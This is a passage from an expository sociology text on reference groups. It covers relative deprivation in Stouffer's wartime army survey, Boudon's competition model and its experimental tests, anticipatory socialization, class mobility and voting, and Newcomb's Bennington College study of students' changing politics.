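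So Davis's arithmetic can explain why privates in one branch were gloomier than privates in the other, but it can't by itself explain why the whole branch was gloomier. To explain that, we also have to assume that feeling deprived lowers men's spirits more than feeling favored raises them. This is quite possible, since men who think the system has cheated them probably complain about it more than lucky men praise it. The share of all men who feel deprived is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when half have been promoted. The Air Corps, at 47 percent, was very close to that point.

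The assumption that comparisons are random matters even more. Suppose every private chooses to compare himself with a sergeant, much as participants in laboratory experiments preferred to look at people who had done better. Both branches had plenty of sergeants, so every private would feel deprived, and the difference between the branches would disappear. The model matches the finding only if soldiers mostly compare themselves with whoever is around. If Davis's explanation is correct, it is evidence that situation imposes comparison groups on people, at least in an army.

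### Boudon's competition

The French sociologist Raymond Boudon proposed a different mechanism in the 1970s. He supposed that men decide whether to compete for promotion, whereas in Davis's model they simply receive it or don't. When prospects improve, so many people may decide to compete that the number of losers rises. Boudon wanted to explain both the army's result and Alexis de Tocqueville's older claim that the French found their condition harder to bear as it improved in the years before the Revolution. Historians dispute whether it was improving, but the idea that progress can cause frustration doesn't depend on that.

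Berger and Diekmann (2015) give an example in which six people each decide, without consulting the others, whether to compete for one position. Anyone who stays out receives 6.50 Swiss francs. Competing costs 1.50 francs, so a loser ends up with 5 francs and a winner with 9. Competing is therefore a better bet than staying out if the chance of winning is above 37.5 percent. The chance is 50 percent with two competitors and 33 percent with three, so competing is the better bet only if no more than two people compete.

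If a second position is added, five competitors would each have a 40 percent chance, which is still good enough, and only a sixth would make competing a bad bet. Doubling the number of positions has raised the number of people who can sensibly compete from two to five. Since nobody knows what the others will do, the game-theoretic solution is for each person to compete with a probability of 43 percent when there is one position and 89 percent when there are two. On average, the share of losers in the group then rises from 26 to 56 percent. Beyond two positions everyone competes, so further positions can only reduce the number of losers. The model therefore predicts that the share of losers follows an upside-down U as positions are added.

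This happens only when the prize is large compared with what people must put in to compete. If everyone would compete anyway, adding positions just reduces the number of losers. Other researchers have found conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect. In Gianluca Manzo's computer simulations, for instance, frustration was higher when people compared themselves with others in their social network than when they compared themselves with everybody.

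Boudon also assumed that losers take winners as their reference group because they put in the same stake and got nothing for it. People who stayed out staked nothing, and he did not count them as deprived. On this view, people who choose to compete take on the comparison whether they want it or not. A clerk who has never applied for the manager's job can be indifferent to the manager, but probably not after she has taken evening classes for the job and failed to get it.

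Joël Berger and Andreas Diekmann tested the model in three laboratory experiments, mostly with Swiss students. Participants played in groups of six for real money, and a lottery decided which competitors won. The second experiment used the payoffs in the example above. The third raised the winners' payoff to 10 francs, so the model predicted that everyone would compete when there were two positions. The table shows the percentage of players who competed and lost.

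| Experiment | Positions | Predicted losers | Actual losers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First (72 students) | 1 | 23.0% | 20.8% |
| | 2 | 50.0% | 22.9% |
| | 5 | 16.7% | 10.4% |
| Second (60 students) | 1 | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| | 2 | 55.5% | 46.7% |
| Third (60 students) | 1 | 38.4% | 36.7% |
| | 2 | 66.7% | 40.0% |

More people competed when there were more positions, as Boudon expected, but with two positions they were more cautious than the theory predicted. The share of losers barely changed in the first and third experiments. In the second it rose by 13 percentage points, which was less than half the predicted increase and could have been due to chance.

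Berger and Diekmann then calculated how unequal the payoffs in each group were, arguing that people who stay out may also envy the winners. Inequality rose in all three experiments when the number of positions doubled, which they took as a sign of greater frustration. This is weak evidence, because payoffs don't measure how people feel. In the first experiment the students also rated their satisfaction, and according to the slides the average was 5.2 with one position, 5.5 with two and 7.5 with five. These ratings don't suggest that better chances made the students less satisfied.

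The results of a much larger experiment departed further from Boudon's predictions. Berger, Diekmann and Wehrli (2024), in *Does Improved Upward Social Mobility Foster Frustration and Conflict?*, recruited 2,114 Americans online and put them in groups of six or twenty. In the groups of twenty, the share of people who competed and lost fell from 53 percent with one position to 38 percent with seven and 11 percent with fifteen. The model had predicted a steep rise and then a fall. The results differed mainly because far too many people competed when positions were scarce. With one position for twenty people, 58 percent competed, compared with the theory's recommendation of about 16 percent.

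The experiment did support Boudon's claim that trying and failing is what makes the comparison painful. On a scale from 0 to 10, losers were about 2.7 points more frustrated than people who had stayed out. Those who stayed out were nearly as content as the winners, which counts against the idea that they envied them. Losers were also the most willing to pay to destroy part of another player's winnings. About 52 percent did so, compared with 40 percent of winners and 22 percent of those who had not competed.

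Berger and colleagues suggest that Boudon's mechanism might still have operated in the wartime army, because soldiers were men and men tend to be more competitive. That defense seems weak, as the women in their own experiment were somewhat more likely to compete than the men. A better one is that a soldier had months to think about promotion and could see who else was after it, whereas the participants made one quick decision about a dollar or two. But Boudon's model explains the survey only if most of the unpromoted military policemen never tried for promotion, while many of the unpromoted airmen tried and failed. We can't tell from the promotion figures whether this is so. Davis's model doesn't need that assumption, and it looks like the better explanation of the army's result.

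### Did the soldiers make these comparisons?

All of this assumes that Stouffer's team was right about whom the soldiers compared themselves with. The team worked out the comparison groups after seeing the answers, and even Pettigrew, who greatly admired Stouffer, calls relative deprivation a "post hoc explanation". If the military police had been gloomier about promotion than the Air Corps, the team could have said that the police envied the Air Corps. Since relative deprivation could have explained either result, the actual result gives it little support.

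Another, simpler explanation is that the men compared their rank mainly with their own expectations rather than with the ranks of other soldiers. In Toby's account, Stouffer concluded that education and membership in the Air Corps led men to expect more promotion than the army gave them. Before he had met any other soldiers, a college man may already have expected to be a sergeant within the year.

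The two explanations are hard to separate, because a man who sees half his comrades promoted has good reason to expect promotion himself. Expectations may better explain the differences by education, since men brought their schooling with them into the Army. A man learned his branch's promotion rate mainly by watching what happened to others, so comparison may better explain the differences between branches. The Air Corps may also have attracted more ambitious men, and comparing men with the same schooling removes only part of that difference.

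Modern researchers have the same trouble. Smith and Huo (2014) discuss studies that calculate how far a person's income falls below that of others with similar demographic characteristics. A larger gap predicts poorer health, more obesity and earlier death. But the researchers chose the comparison, and the people in the study may never have made it. Regular contact is evidently not enough to prompt a comparison, since sanitation workers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, regularly collected garbage from the homes of the wealthy but did not measure themselves against the people who lived there.

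The usual reply is that an explanation devised afterwards can still be right, and can be tested by checking what else it predicts. In *On Sociological Theories of the Middle Range*, Merton gives the example of families hit by a disaster. Common sense suggests that the more a family loses, the more deprived it will feel. Relative deprivation suggests otherwise, because families who lose a lot tend to live where the damage is worst, among neighbors who have lost even more. Research on disaster victims found that the feeling of being better off than others increased with a family's losses, and fell only among those who had lost the most.

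This is better evidence than the army survey, because the result goes against common sense and the researchers had asked people how they compared with others. It also supports the view that surroundings determine the comparison, since people who lost a roof didn't choose to live next door to someone who lost a whole house. But it can't show what military policemen were thinking in the 1940s, and probably nothing can now. The army result is best treated as the source of a good hypothesis that later studies had to test.

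### Measuring the resentment itself

In those later studies, researchers ask people directly whether they feel worse off than they should be. Pettigrew counts this feeling as relative deprivation only if a person compares themselves or their group with someone else, judges that they are at a disadvantage, and resents the disadvantage as unfair. By this standard, Stouffer's survey question did not measure relative deprivation, because it mentioned no comparison, disadvantage or resentment.

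In 2012 Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues combined the results of 210 studies, which had about 186,000 respondents in total. Researchers had used relative deprivation to predict protest, crime, achievement at work, prejudice, illness and other outcomes, often with weak and inconsistent results. The team wanted to know whether the theory was wrong or researchers were measuring the feeling badly. They found that the relationships were stronger when the measures were better, when the questions covered anger or a sense of injustice as well as the judgment of being worse off, and when the feeling and the outcome concerned the same thing.

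The last of these draws on the sociologist W. G. Runciman's distinction between feeling that you are deprived and feeling that your group is. A nurse who thinks the hospital underpays her in particular may look for another job. If she thinks hospitals underpay all nurses, she is more likely to join a strike. Her feelings about her own pay should therefore only weakly predict whether she will strike, yet many studies had used feelings of personal deprivation to predict collective action.

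Pettigrew thinks that mistakes of this kind explain why sociologists largely gave up on the concept. In the 1970s it became known mainly as a theory of rebellion, and the best-known book on the subject, Ted Gurr's *Why Men Rebel*, measured it with economic and political statistics for whole countries. Such statistics can't show whether anyone feels cheated, or whether those who do are the ones who rebel. When these measures did not predict unrest very well, sociologists blamed the idea. Pettigrew's complaint is fair, although Stouffer had taken a similar risk when he used the promotion rates of whole branches to explain what individual soldiers felt.

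The finding about anger is not very surprising, since people who say they are angry about their position are likely to protest more. Some people who score highly on anger may also be angry for reasons unrelated to comparison, and may look for someone better off only when answering the questionnaire. Most of the evidence is correlational. The judgment of being worse off, without the anger, is closer to what Stouffer and Merton had in mind, but it is a weaker predictor.

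Smith, Ryan and colleagues (2018), in *Cultural Values Moderate the Impact of Relative Deprivation*, later analyzed 303 effect sizes from 31 countries, with 200,578 participants. Relative deprivation predicted outcomes from life satisfaction to collective action, and more strongly in individualistic countries than in collectivist ones, perhaps because people who see success as a personal achievement find it harder to accept falling behind. If so, the same promotion rates might have caused less discontent in the army of a more collectivist country.

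## Recruits who adopted the army's values before promotion

*The American Soldier* also gave Merton and Kitt some evidence about normative reference groups. Stouffer's staff asked privates how far they agreed with the army's official values, and later checked which of them had been promoted. The privates who had agreed most were the most likely to have been promoted.

This was a panel study, meaning that the researchers followed the same men over time. The men gave their opinions while they were still privates, so promotion can't have caused those opinions. That makes the study more informative than most surveys. If researchers question everyone only once and find that sergeants think better of army discipline than privates do, the sergeants may have come to approve of it only after they were promoted.

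Merton and Kitt took the result as a case of anticipatory socialization, which means adopting a group's values in the hope of joining it. The official values were mainly those of the officers, so a private who endorsed them was taking his standards from a group he didn't belong to. Earlier theory barely covered such cases. In *La notion de socialisation anticipatrice*, a short selection from his work in French, Merton points out that the philosopher George Herbert Mead described people as seeing themselves through the eyes of others, but always assumed that these others belonged to the same group. Mead had only anecdotes to go on and didn't raise the question of outside groups.

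### What the private gains and what he risks

Merton argued that adopting a group's values in advance can make it easier to get into the group and then to adjust to it. The promotion data support the claim about getting in. Merton admitted that he had no good evidence about adjustment, but he thought researchers could get some fairly easily. They could study men who had become sergeants and check whether those who had believed in the army as privates found the new job easier than those who had not.

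Merton held that anticipatory socialization helps the individual only in a fairly open social structure, where enough of those who prepare for a higher group eventually enter it. In a closed structure, the higher group refuses them, and their own group may reject them for having tried. The textbook chapter *Theory of Reference Group* describes a village boy from a lower-middle-class family who copies the manners of pupils at Doon School, an elite Indian boarding school. He will probably fit in sooner if the school admits him, but if he has no chance of a place, he makes himself disliked in the village for nothing and becomes what Merton called a "marginal man", who stands at the edge of several groups and belongs to none.

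A private may suffer some of this harm even if he is later promoted. Merton and Kitt noticed that conduct officers see as conformity may look like disloyalty to the other privates. A man whose comrades stop talking to him has more reason to want his officers' good opinion, so a choice he first made freely may become hard to reverse.

Openness also affects whether people compare themselves with a higher group at all. Merton thought that people in a closed system seldom take a group they can't enter as their reference group, and so feel less deprived. People shut out of one group may turn to another that is more willing to accept them. *Reference Groups* adds that believing in mobility may be enough to make people look to a higher group, even if the belief is mistaken. If so, we would expect more anticipatory socialization in the Air Corps than in the military police, because airmen saw men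 like themselves promoted about twice as often. The privates who prepared hardest for promotion might then have been in the branch where, on Stouffer's evidence, men had the lowest opinion of the promotion system.

A group that might one day admit someone already has some power over them, because it can make conformity a condition of admission. This complicates Hyman's view that groups a person merely looks up to can influence them only through identification. A private who hopes to become a sergeant may express views the army approves of without holding them, especially if he doubts that his questionnaire answers are confidential. His answers would then reflect his ambition rather than his values.

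### Eulau's limit and Litwak's stepping stones

The political scientist Heinz Eulau suggested that people can learn a group's attitudes before they join it, but not its conduct. They have little opportunity to practice the skills the new role requires, and nobody corrects their mistakes. A private can come to believe in strict discipline by thinking about it or by listening to a sergeant he admires, but he is unlikely to learn how to get tired men to dig a latrine that way.

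If Eulau is right, anticipatory socialization should ease a new sergeant's adjustment less than Merton hoped, since many difficulties of a new job are about what to do rather than what to believe. But some institutions let people practice conduct in advance. Medical students, for example, learn much of a doctor's conduct by examining patients under supervision long before they qualify. Eulau's hypothesis seems more plausible where a group hides its work from outsiders, or where aspirants have no authority to try the work.

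The sociologist Eugene Litwak questioned the assumption that people moving up must turn against the group they are leaving. In some careers, good standing in one group is a condition of entering the next, and Litwak called such groups stepping stones. A trainee solicitor who wants to become a partner has good reason to be a good trainee and to get on with the other trainees. She can take both trainees and partners as reference groups, and loyalty to the trainees doesn't hurt her chances of promotion.

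Litwak restricted this to situations of "ordered change", in which everyone knows which group leads to which. The idea doesn't help the village boy, because Doon School gives no weight to his popularity in the village. An army is an intermediate case. The ranks form an obvious sequence, and a private whom all the other privates detest would probably make a poor sergeant, so officers have some reason to care what the men think of him. But the men may detest him because he agrees with the officers. Litwak's stepping stones remove the conflict only if the lower group can tolerate the values of the higher one.

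### How much of the old group remains

People who do move up may keep some of the standards of the group they left. Hyman mentions people who remember old reference groups long after leaving them, and others who drop a recent group entirely in their enthusiasm for a new one. Sociologists of class have tried to measure where most people fall between these extremes.

Their usual tool is the diagonal reference model, which Michael Sobel introduced in the 1980s. A researcher makes a table with fathers' classes down the side and sons' classes across the top. The men on the diagonal are in the same class as their fathers, and the model takes their average attitude as the standard of that class. The expected attitude of a man who has moved is then a weighted average of two of these standards:

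expected attitude = *w* × (average of those who stayed in the origin class) + (1 − *w*) × (average of those always in the destination class)

Suppose that 70 percent of manual workers whose fathers were manual workers support a left-wing party, compared with 30 percent of managers whose fathers were managers. If *w* is 0.4, the expected support among managers whose fathers were manual workers is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46 percent. If *w* were 0, these managers would vote like those whose fathers were managers, and if it were 1, they would vote like manual workers whose fathers were manual workers.

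De Graaf, Nieuwbeerta and Heath (1995), in *Class Mobility and Political Preferences*, estimated the weights from the answers of 33,222 men in 55 surveys conducted in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States between 1964 and 1990. They left women for separate treatment because a married woman's class can depend on her husband's job as well as her own. They averaged the log odds of left-wing support rather than the percentages, but this makes little difference near the middle of the scale. It changes the answer in the example above from 46 percent to 45.8 percent.

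De Graaf and colleagues put the average weight of the destination class at 0.585, which leaves 0.415 for the class of origin. The table gives the percentage of British men who supported Labour, for manual workers and for the "service class" of professionals, administrators and managers. The last column applies the average weights to the two unmixed groups, without the researchers' adjustments for religion, age and period.

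| Father's class | Son's class | Supported Labour | Expected from the weights |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Manual | Manual | 61% | |
| Manual | Service | 27% | 29% |
| Service | Manual | 35% | 37% |
| Service | Service | 13% | |

Even this rough calculation comes within a couple of points of the actual figure. Men who had left the working class were about twice as likely to support Labour as men born into the service class, but less than half as likely as workers who were still working class.

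The weight of a man's class of origin also fell with age, from 0.525 at 18, slightly more than the weight of his current class, to 0.290 at 65. De Graaf and colleagues call this acculturation and argue that it is hard to explain without some influence from the people around him. If men voted only for their economic interests, a worker's son who became a manager should vote like other managers as soon as he earned a manager's salary. The slow change looks more like the result of gradually acquiring new friends and a new normative reference group.

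This inference is reasonable but not secure. The surveys questioned each man once, so the 65-year-olds were a different generation from the 18-year-olds and may always have differed from them. Economic interest could also produce a gradual change. A young man from a comfortable family who works in a factory may expect to leave within a few years, and it would be sensible for him to vote for the interests of the class he expects to return to. At 60 he probably no longer expects to leave.

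### Do people adopt the higher class?

Current class seemed to influence the politics of men who had moved between classes about equally, whether they had moved up or down. This is some evidence against the idea that people freely choose the more prestigious reference group to feel better about themselves. If they did, a worker's son who became a manager would quickly adopt the politics of managers, while a manager's son who became a worker would keep his father's. Several sociologists had predicted this pattern. De Graaf and colleagues tested three versions of it, in which men moving up changed further, faster, or both, but none fitted well enough to justify the extra complexity.

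Clifford and Heath (1993), in *The Political Consequences of Social Mobility*, did find a difference in support for the Labour Party. Men who had moved down from the salariat (roughly the same professional and managerial class) were more likely to keep the voting habits of their origins than men who had moved up into it. They suggested the reason was countermobility, the tendency of people who have dropped out of their parents' class to return to it later.

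If that explanation is right, some of these voters were taking their politics from a class they expected to belong to. This is close to anticipatory socialization, except that they had grown up in that class and only had to keep its values. Their behavior would also be hard to distinguish from snobbery, since a man may vote with his father's class because he expects to rejoin it or because he likes to think he still belongs to it.

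De Graaf and colleagues were surprised to find that the same weights fitted all four countries. Merton's argument about open and closed structures might lead us to expect the destination class to have more influence in the United States, which many people think of as the more open society, and they had expected something similar. Class made much less difference to voting in America than in Britain, but the balance between old class and new was about the same. This doesn't refute Merton, because Americans' chances of moving between classes, relative to one another, were not unusually high, and the model describes people who had already moved rather than those who hoped to.

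But the balance varies with the question. In Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, people's class origins predicted their votes nearly as well as their current social and economic position did. Perhaps the referendum had more to do with the sort of place and family people came from than an ordinary election does.

Newcomers might also change the class they join. De Graaf and colleagues checked whether men born into a class moved to the left when more people with left-wing backgrounds entered it, and found no sign that they did. They also found no convincing evidence that some classes influence newcomers more than others. One explanation they offer is that a class is too loose a group for this sort of influence, because its members mix with outsiders much more than, say, school pupils do.

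### Opinions measured before the move

A weighted average describes the views movers end up with, but it can't show how they came to hold them. The managers in the first example, 46 percent of whom support the left, may have changed their minds after promotion, or beforehand in the hope of being promoted. It is also possible that none of them changed.

Suppose there are 150 sons of manual workers, of whom 93 support the left and 57 do not. Managers prefer to promote people who share their politics, so they promote 23 of the 93 and 27 of the 57. The left then has the support of 46 percent of the 50 new managers and 70 percent of the 100 sons who remain manual workers. The model would fit these figures perfectly with *w* at 0.4, and a researcher might conclude that the new managers had absorbed 60 percent of their new class's outlook, when in fact the promotions had sorted people by opinions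 they already held.

To rule this out, a researcher has to question people before they move, as Stouffer's staff did. But the army panel rules out only the possibility that promotion changed the men's opinions. Suppose the staff questioned two privates in June. Carl comes from a military family and has approved of army discipline since he was ten. Joe complained about it when he arrived, decided in the spring that he wanted to be a sergeant, and has talked himself into believing in it. Both men give the same answers in June, and both are sergeants by Christmas. Only Joe is a case of anticipatory socialization, but the panel can't distinguish him from Carl. This difficulty of telling whether a group changed someone's values or merely matched them is the selection problem.

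A researcher could tell the two men apart by asking them about their values twice before any promotions, and asking each time whether they wanted promotion. If Merton and Kitt are right, privates who want promotion should move toward the official values between the two surveys, and those who don't want it should keep the views they had. Following the men the army passed over would also help. Joe adopted his opinions in the hope of promotion, so they may weaken once he gives up hope, but Carl's probably won't.

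The result is even harder to interpret because officers decided who was promoted. They may have favored men who agreed with them, or they may have looked only for good soldiers, who happened to agree with the army more often. Stouffer's staff had some evidence linking attitudes to performance. Companies with the worst attitudes before the Normandy landings later had over 50 percent more non-battle casualties, many of them psychological, than companies in the same regiment with better attitudes. Officers who promoted the more willing men may therefore have been choosing sensibly rather than rewarding flattery.

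Selection by gatekeepers is compatible with Merton's claim that conformity helps people to rise, and is probably the main way it helps. But it doesn't explain why the successful men conformed. If officers promote whoever agrees with them, Carl and Joe will both do well, and the survey will show the same link between conformity and promotion whether the army is full of Carls or Joes. Researchers could test the officers' role by looking at a branch where officers had no say in promotion, such as one that promoted strictly by length of service or by a written examination. If conformist privates did no better there, the officers' preferences would explain most of the link.

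A study from the 1950s came closer to separating these processes. The social psychologist Seymour Lieberman surveyed the workers at an American appliance company about management and the union. Over the next year or so, a few dozen of them became foremen, whom the company chose, or union stewards, whom the workers elected. Lieberman compared them with workers who had stayed in their old jobs but had similar backgrounds and had given similar answers in the original survey. The new foremen had become more favorable to management, and the new stewards, to a lesser extent, more favorable to the union.

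Because Lieberman matched the workers on their earlier opinions, selection by managers or voters can't easily explain the difference. Anticipation is harder to rule out, because a worker who learned he was in line for foreman might have started to see the company's point of view weeks before he got the job, and Lieberman had no survey from those weeks. But when business declined, the company returned some foremen to the shop floor, and their opinions moved back toward those they had held as workers. They had presumably not been hoping for demotion, so this second change looks like an effect of the job and the people they now worked beside.

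## Bennington College and students who changed their politics

More than a decade before Lieberman surveyed the appliance workers, Newcomb followed the whole student body of Bennington, a small, new women's college in Vermont. Most of the students came from wealthy, conservative homes, and on average they became more liberal with each year they stayed.

The college was an experiment in progressive education. *The Times Challenge* (1935), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, the Crimson, praised Bennington for making creative and individual work part of every subject, which Harvard had not done. Newcomb believed in such experiments and joined the faculty in 1934. According to Philip Converse's memoir *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, Newcomb realized only after moving to Vermont that the students were all "upper crust". He had joined the Socialist Party during the Depression, and at Bennington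 he helped to organize student political groups and a teachers' union, so he was helping, in a small way, to cause the change he was studying.

Newcomb measured students' politics mainly with a scale of Political and Economic Progressivism. Students rated how far they agreed with 26 statements about issues such as unemployment, public relief and the rights of unions. He gave them the scale repeatedly between 1935 and 1939 so he could follow the same women through college, and he also interviewed some of them.

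The change was easy to see in the 1936 presidential election, when the Republican Alf Landon ran against Franklin Roosevelt. Newcomb asked the students whom they preferred.

| Class | Landon | Roosevelt | Socialist or Communist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First-year students | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Sophomores | 43% | 43% | 15% |
| Juniors and seniors | 15% | 54% | 30% |

Between 60 and 70 percent of the parents in each group preferred Landon. The first-year students had much the same politics as their parents, but the juniors and seniors did not.

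### Was it the college?

The difference is too big to be explained by conservative students dropping out. Some may have left, since Feldman (1970), in *Research Strategies in Studying College Impact*, concluded from a large review of the research that students who fit badly with a college are more likely to drop out. But if 100 first-year students divide as in the table, 62 of them favor Landon. To bring his support down to about 15 percent through departures alone, 55 of the 62 would have to leave and all of the other 38 would have to stay. Newcomb's repeated tests also showed individual women changing.

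The whole country might have been moving left too. *Dem Rep Soc Comm* (2016), a blog post about old student polls, compares 14 elite colleges that held polls in both 1932 and 1936, and Republican support fell at 11. Some of the change in a Bennington student's scores over those years may therefore have had little to do with Bennington. But a national shift doesn't explain the differences between classes in the table, since all the classes answered during the same campaign.

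Vassar, an older and larger women's college, offers a rough comparison. Vassar's chronology (1936) reports that in a straw poll there in October 1936, 60 percent of the 916 students who voted chose Landon and 28 percent chose Roosevelt. Vassar as a whole thus voted almost exactly like Bennington's first-year students. If each Vassar class had voted like the same class at Bennington, and the four classes had been equal in size, Landon would have received only about 34 percent. Vassar's students may have arrived more conservative than Bennington's, so they aren't a proper control group, but the comparison suggests that three years at just any women's college would not have had the same effect. Bennington's older students were also well to the left of students in general. In a national student poll that month, also reported in Vassar's chronology, Roosevelt beat Landon by only 38,977 votes to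 35,702.

The students' courses don't seem to have been responsible. Attitude change was only slightly related to what a student studied, although the gap between students of literature and social science and those of science and music widened a little. Music students would also have heard about the New Deal outside class, such as at dinner. *McAdam, Doug. (1989) The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (2008), a set of course notes that also covers the later book on the Bennington women, attributes the spread of liberal ideas to a close-knit community and a faculty with hardly any conservatives.

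### Which group the students took as their standard

All the students belonged to the college, so membership can't explain why some changed and others did not. In a 1937 textbook quoted by Hyman, Newcomb and his coauthors Gardner and Lois Murphy had argued that personality determines whether people keep their allegiance to "inherited groups" and, if not, where they transfer it. At Bennington, Newcomb therefore asked how each student related herself to the community. He did not use Hyman's term "reference group" at first, but he restated the study in those terms in 1948.

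Newcomb interviewed seniors from the two ends of his scale. Many of the liberal ones had taken the college community as their standard, and some had also turned against their parents, who then served as a negative reference group. Some of the conservatives kept their families as their standard and gave the college little weight. Others knew exactly what the college stood for and disliked it. Still others relied on a small circle of conservative friends, and some of these students did not realize how unusual their opinions were.

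One conservative senior told Newcomb that she had wanted to argue with the noisy liberals but had been too afraid. She couldn't compete with them, so she shut out what they said and held on to her father's ideas. She thought that for at least two years the college had not influenced her, though she had lived among liberals all that time. Her family was her reference group, no doubt partly because she admired her father, but also because she had failed to win a place among the liberals.

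A liberal senior described the opposite experience. Soon after arriving, she noticed that liberal views had prestige on campus, and she adopted them for that reason. Later she felt secure enough not to need the prestige, but she kept the views because she had come to care about the problems they addressed. If her account is accurate, it is a clear example of wanting approval leading to a normative reference group. But she was looking back over several years and had an obvious reason to prefer a story in which she ends up sincere.

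Other students' votes confirm that she was right about the prestige. Newcomb asked students to name the classmates most worthy to represent the college at a gathering with other colleges, and the women named most often were markedly less conservative than the rest. Liberal students were also more likely to hold leadership positions, and students rated their more liberal classmates as closer friends. Converse notes that attitudes changed most among students who were most involved in college life and most respected by their peers.

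These results suggest that the community rewarded liberal opinions with approval, but it is also possible that students adopted the opinions of classmates who were already popular, or that a third characteristic produced both the popularity and the change in opinions. According to a short entry printed with *Reference Groups*, Newcomb described the women who changed most as independent of their parents, socially confident and able to alter their habits to get what they wanted. A confident young woman who no longer needs her father's approval will probably make friends easily and will also find it easier to vote differently from him.

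Family still mattered a good deal. The course notes report that about 60 percent of the students from conservative families stayed Republican, while about 90 percent of those from liberal families stayed liberal. The first figure presumably includes new students, because otherwise it would not fit the 1936 preferences of the juniors and seniors. Students from conservative families were about four times as likely as those from liberal families to abandon their parents' politics, as we would expect if the college made students more liberal.

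### Twenty-five and fifty years later

The students might have been saying what people on campus wanted to hear. Hyman's hypothesis allows for this, since it holds that people express the attitudes of their membership group but hold those of their reference group. The students also knew that the man who surveyed them was a socialist. If they were pretending, they should have gone back to their parents' politics after they left.

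Most of them did not. Newcomb studied them again around 1960, when they were in their early forties, and the results appeared in the book *Persistence and change* (1967). He divided 130 of the women into four groups by their scores when they left college and asked which candidate they had preferred in the 1960 presidential election.

| Score on leaving college | Nixon | Kennedy | Share for Kennedy |
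|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Least conservative quarter | 3 | 30 | 91% |
| Second quarter | 8 | 25 | 76% |
| Third quarter | 18 | 13 | 42% |
| Most conservative quarter | 22 | 11 | 33% |

A questionnaire from the late 1930s predicted these votes remarkably well. The women who had arrived at Bennington liberal had no change to undo, which might explain some of this accuracy, but Converse reports that the views of those whom the college had converted were just as stable. This is good evidence that most of the converts had meant what they said.

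In the 1980s Newcomb and two other social psychologists, Duane Alwin and Ronald Cohen, contacted the women again. They planned to interview about 400 of them by telephone, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. Newcomb died in December 1984, and Alwin and Cohen completed the book, which appeared in 1991. In the 1984 election about 73 percent of the Bennington women preferred the Democrat, Walter Mondale, compared with about a quarter of American women of the same age and education. The college may not have caused the whole difference, because the women in the comparison group didn't necessarily come from the kind of family that would send a daughter to Bennington.

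### Why the new views lasted

Newcomb thought the women had kept their politics largely because of the people around them. After college they chose husbands and friends who shared their views, which made the views easy to keep. A liberal graduate who married a liberal lawyer would hear her opinions repeated at home, and probably at most of the dinner parties she went to.

On this account, the women chose a reference group using values they had acquired in an earlier one. This also means that a new group that matches someone's values can still affect them by protecting those values from pressure. The psychologist David Sears argued in 1990 that an attitude may stay the same either because the person resists pressure or because there isn't any. We can't judge how firmly a woman held her opinions from fifty years of stability if nobody she liked ever disagreed with her.

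One could check whether graduates who married conservatives returned to conservative views. Even if they did, the result would be ambiguous, because a woman who agrees to marry a conservative may already be losing interest in the New Deal.

A simpler explanation is that people seldom change their politics much after early adulthood, whomever they marry. Krosnick and Alwin tested this on three national panels of American voters in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, and found that people were highly open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much less so afterwards. Sears and Carolyn Funk also found great stability in 1,272 people of high intelligence with no connection to Bennington. The correlation between their political leanings in 1940 and in 1977 was about 0.65, where 1 would mean that everybody kept the same position relative to the others. So we don't need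 liberal husbands to explain why the Bennington women changed so little, though spouses might help to explain the stability of people in general, since most people marry someone with fairly similar politics.

The sociologist Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, gives the social explanation some support. He compared 212 volunteers with 118 people who had applied but did not go. The two groups had been similar in many ways on their application forms, yet the volunteers were far more politically active afterwards, and the most active were those who stayed in touch with other volunteers. This comparison is better than most because everyone in it had wanted to go. But some of those who stayed home had changed their minds, and the most committed volunteers are also the most likely to have kept in touch.

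### Values that came before the group

The army survey had a selection problem because it couldn't distinguish Joe, who adopted the army's values, from Carl, who had always had them. Newcomb largely solved this problem by testing students repeatedly. A student who arrived liberal and stayed liberal would show no change, and whole classes changed. The tests can't show why some students took the college as their standard and others did not, or whether taking it as their standard caused the change.

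The psychologist Ruth Hartley studied this choice directly in the 1950s. She measured how far new students at a large college had accepted it as a reference group, using a long questionnaire with high reliability, and compared the results with their other characteristics. *Reference Groups* summarizes what she found:

- Some students had a generally accepting personality and were readier to take on any new group.
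- Students were more likely to adopt the college community if they thought it met their personal needs.
- They were also more likely to adopt it if its values, as they saw them, matched their own.

Hyman concluded that some of the apparent influence of reference groups on values may be "spurious", because the values came first and determined the choice of group. If students attached to a liberal college are more liberal than students who are not, the reason may only be that liberals are more likely to become attached to such a college.

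Hartley's finding has a similar weakness. She related attachment to the values that students *perceived* in the college, and people tend to assume that a group they like agrees with them. A student who has been happy for a term may also have already picked up some of the college's values, and so report a good match. If attachment can produce a match as well as result from one, we can't tell from the correlation how much each effect contributed. Hartley's result about needs seems safer. It also fits Newcomb's conservative senior, who got very little from the college community and kept her distance from it.

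In a subtler form of selection, people choose a group because their views are already moving toward it. A student might arrive at Bennington as a Republican, but already tired of her parents and curious about politics, then make liberal friends and become a socialist by her third year. Newcomb's scale would record a large change, and she would tell an interviewer that she had measured herself by the college. But she might have sought out socialists at Vassar and changed in the same way there.

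This doubt affects the comparison between students much more than the comparison between classes. It is hard to believe that nearly all of Bennington's Republicans were about to change their minds anyway, so something about the college very probably moved the average. The evidence that the college did this by becoming the students' reference group is weaker, because it rests on interviews and on the link between political change and involvement in college life. A student's existing inclinations could have produced both the change and the involvement.

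If students adopt the standards of their campus, the direction of change should depend on the campus, and later research at other colleges gives this a little support. Feldman and Newcomb's review of forty years of studies found that American students typically became more liberal at college, but that might only be an effect of education or growing up. Dooley (2021) cites a study by Eric Dey that used surveys of students at up to 379 institutions between 1966 and 1991. It found that students became more liberal at liberal institutions and more conservative at conservative ones. Mendelberg, McCabe and Thal (2016) found that campuses with many affluent students can push those students toward economic conservatism. Bennington was about as affluent as a college could be and moved its students the other way, so student wealth can't be the only thing that determines what a campus approves of.

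Even these comparisons involve students who had chosen their colleges. Feldman found that students tend to enter settings that suit them, and that the settings then strengthen the traits that led them there. He called this accentuation. A conservative student who picks a conservative college and leaves it more conservative has been influenced by a group, but one she chose because it agreed with her. To separate the group's influence from the student's choice, a researcher needs students who did not choose their group, ideally because they were assigned to it at random.

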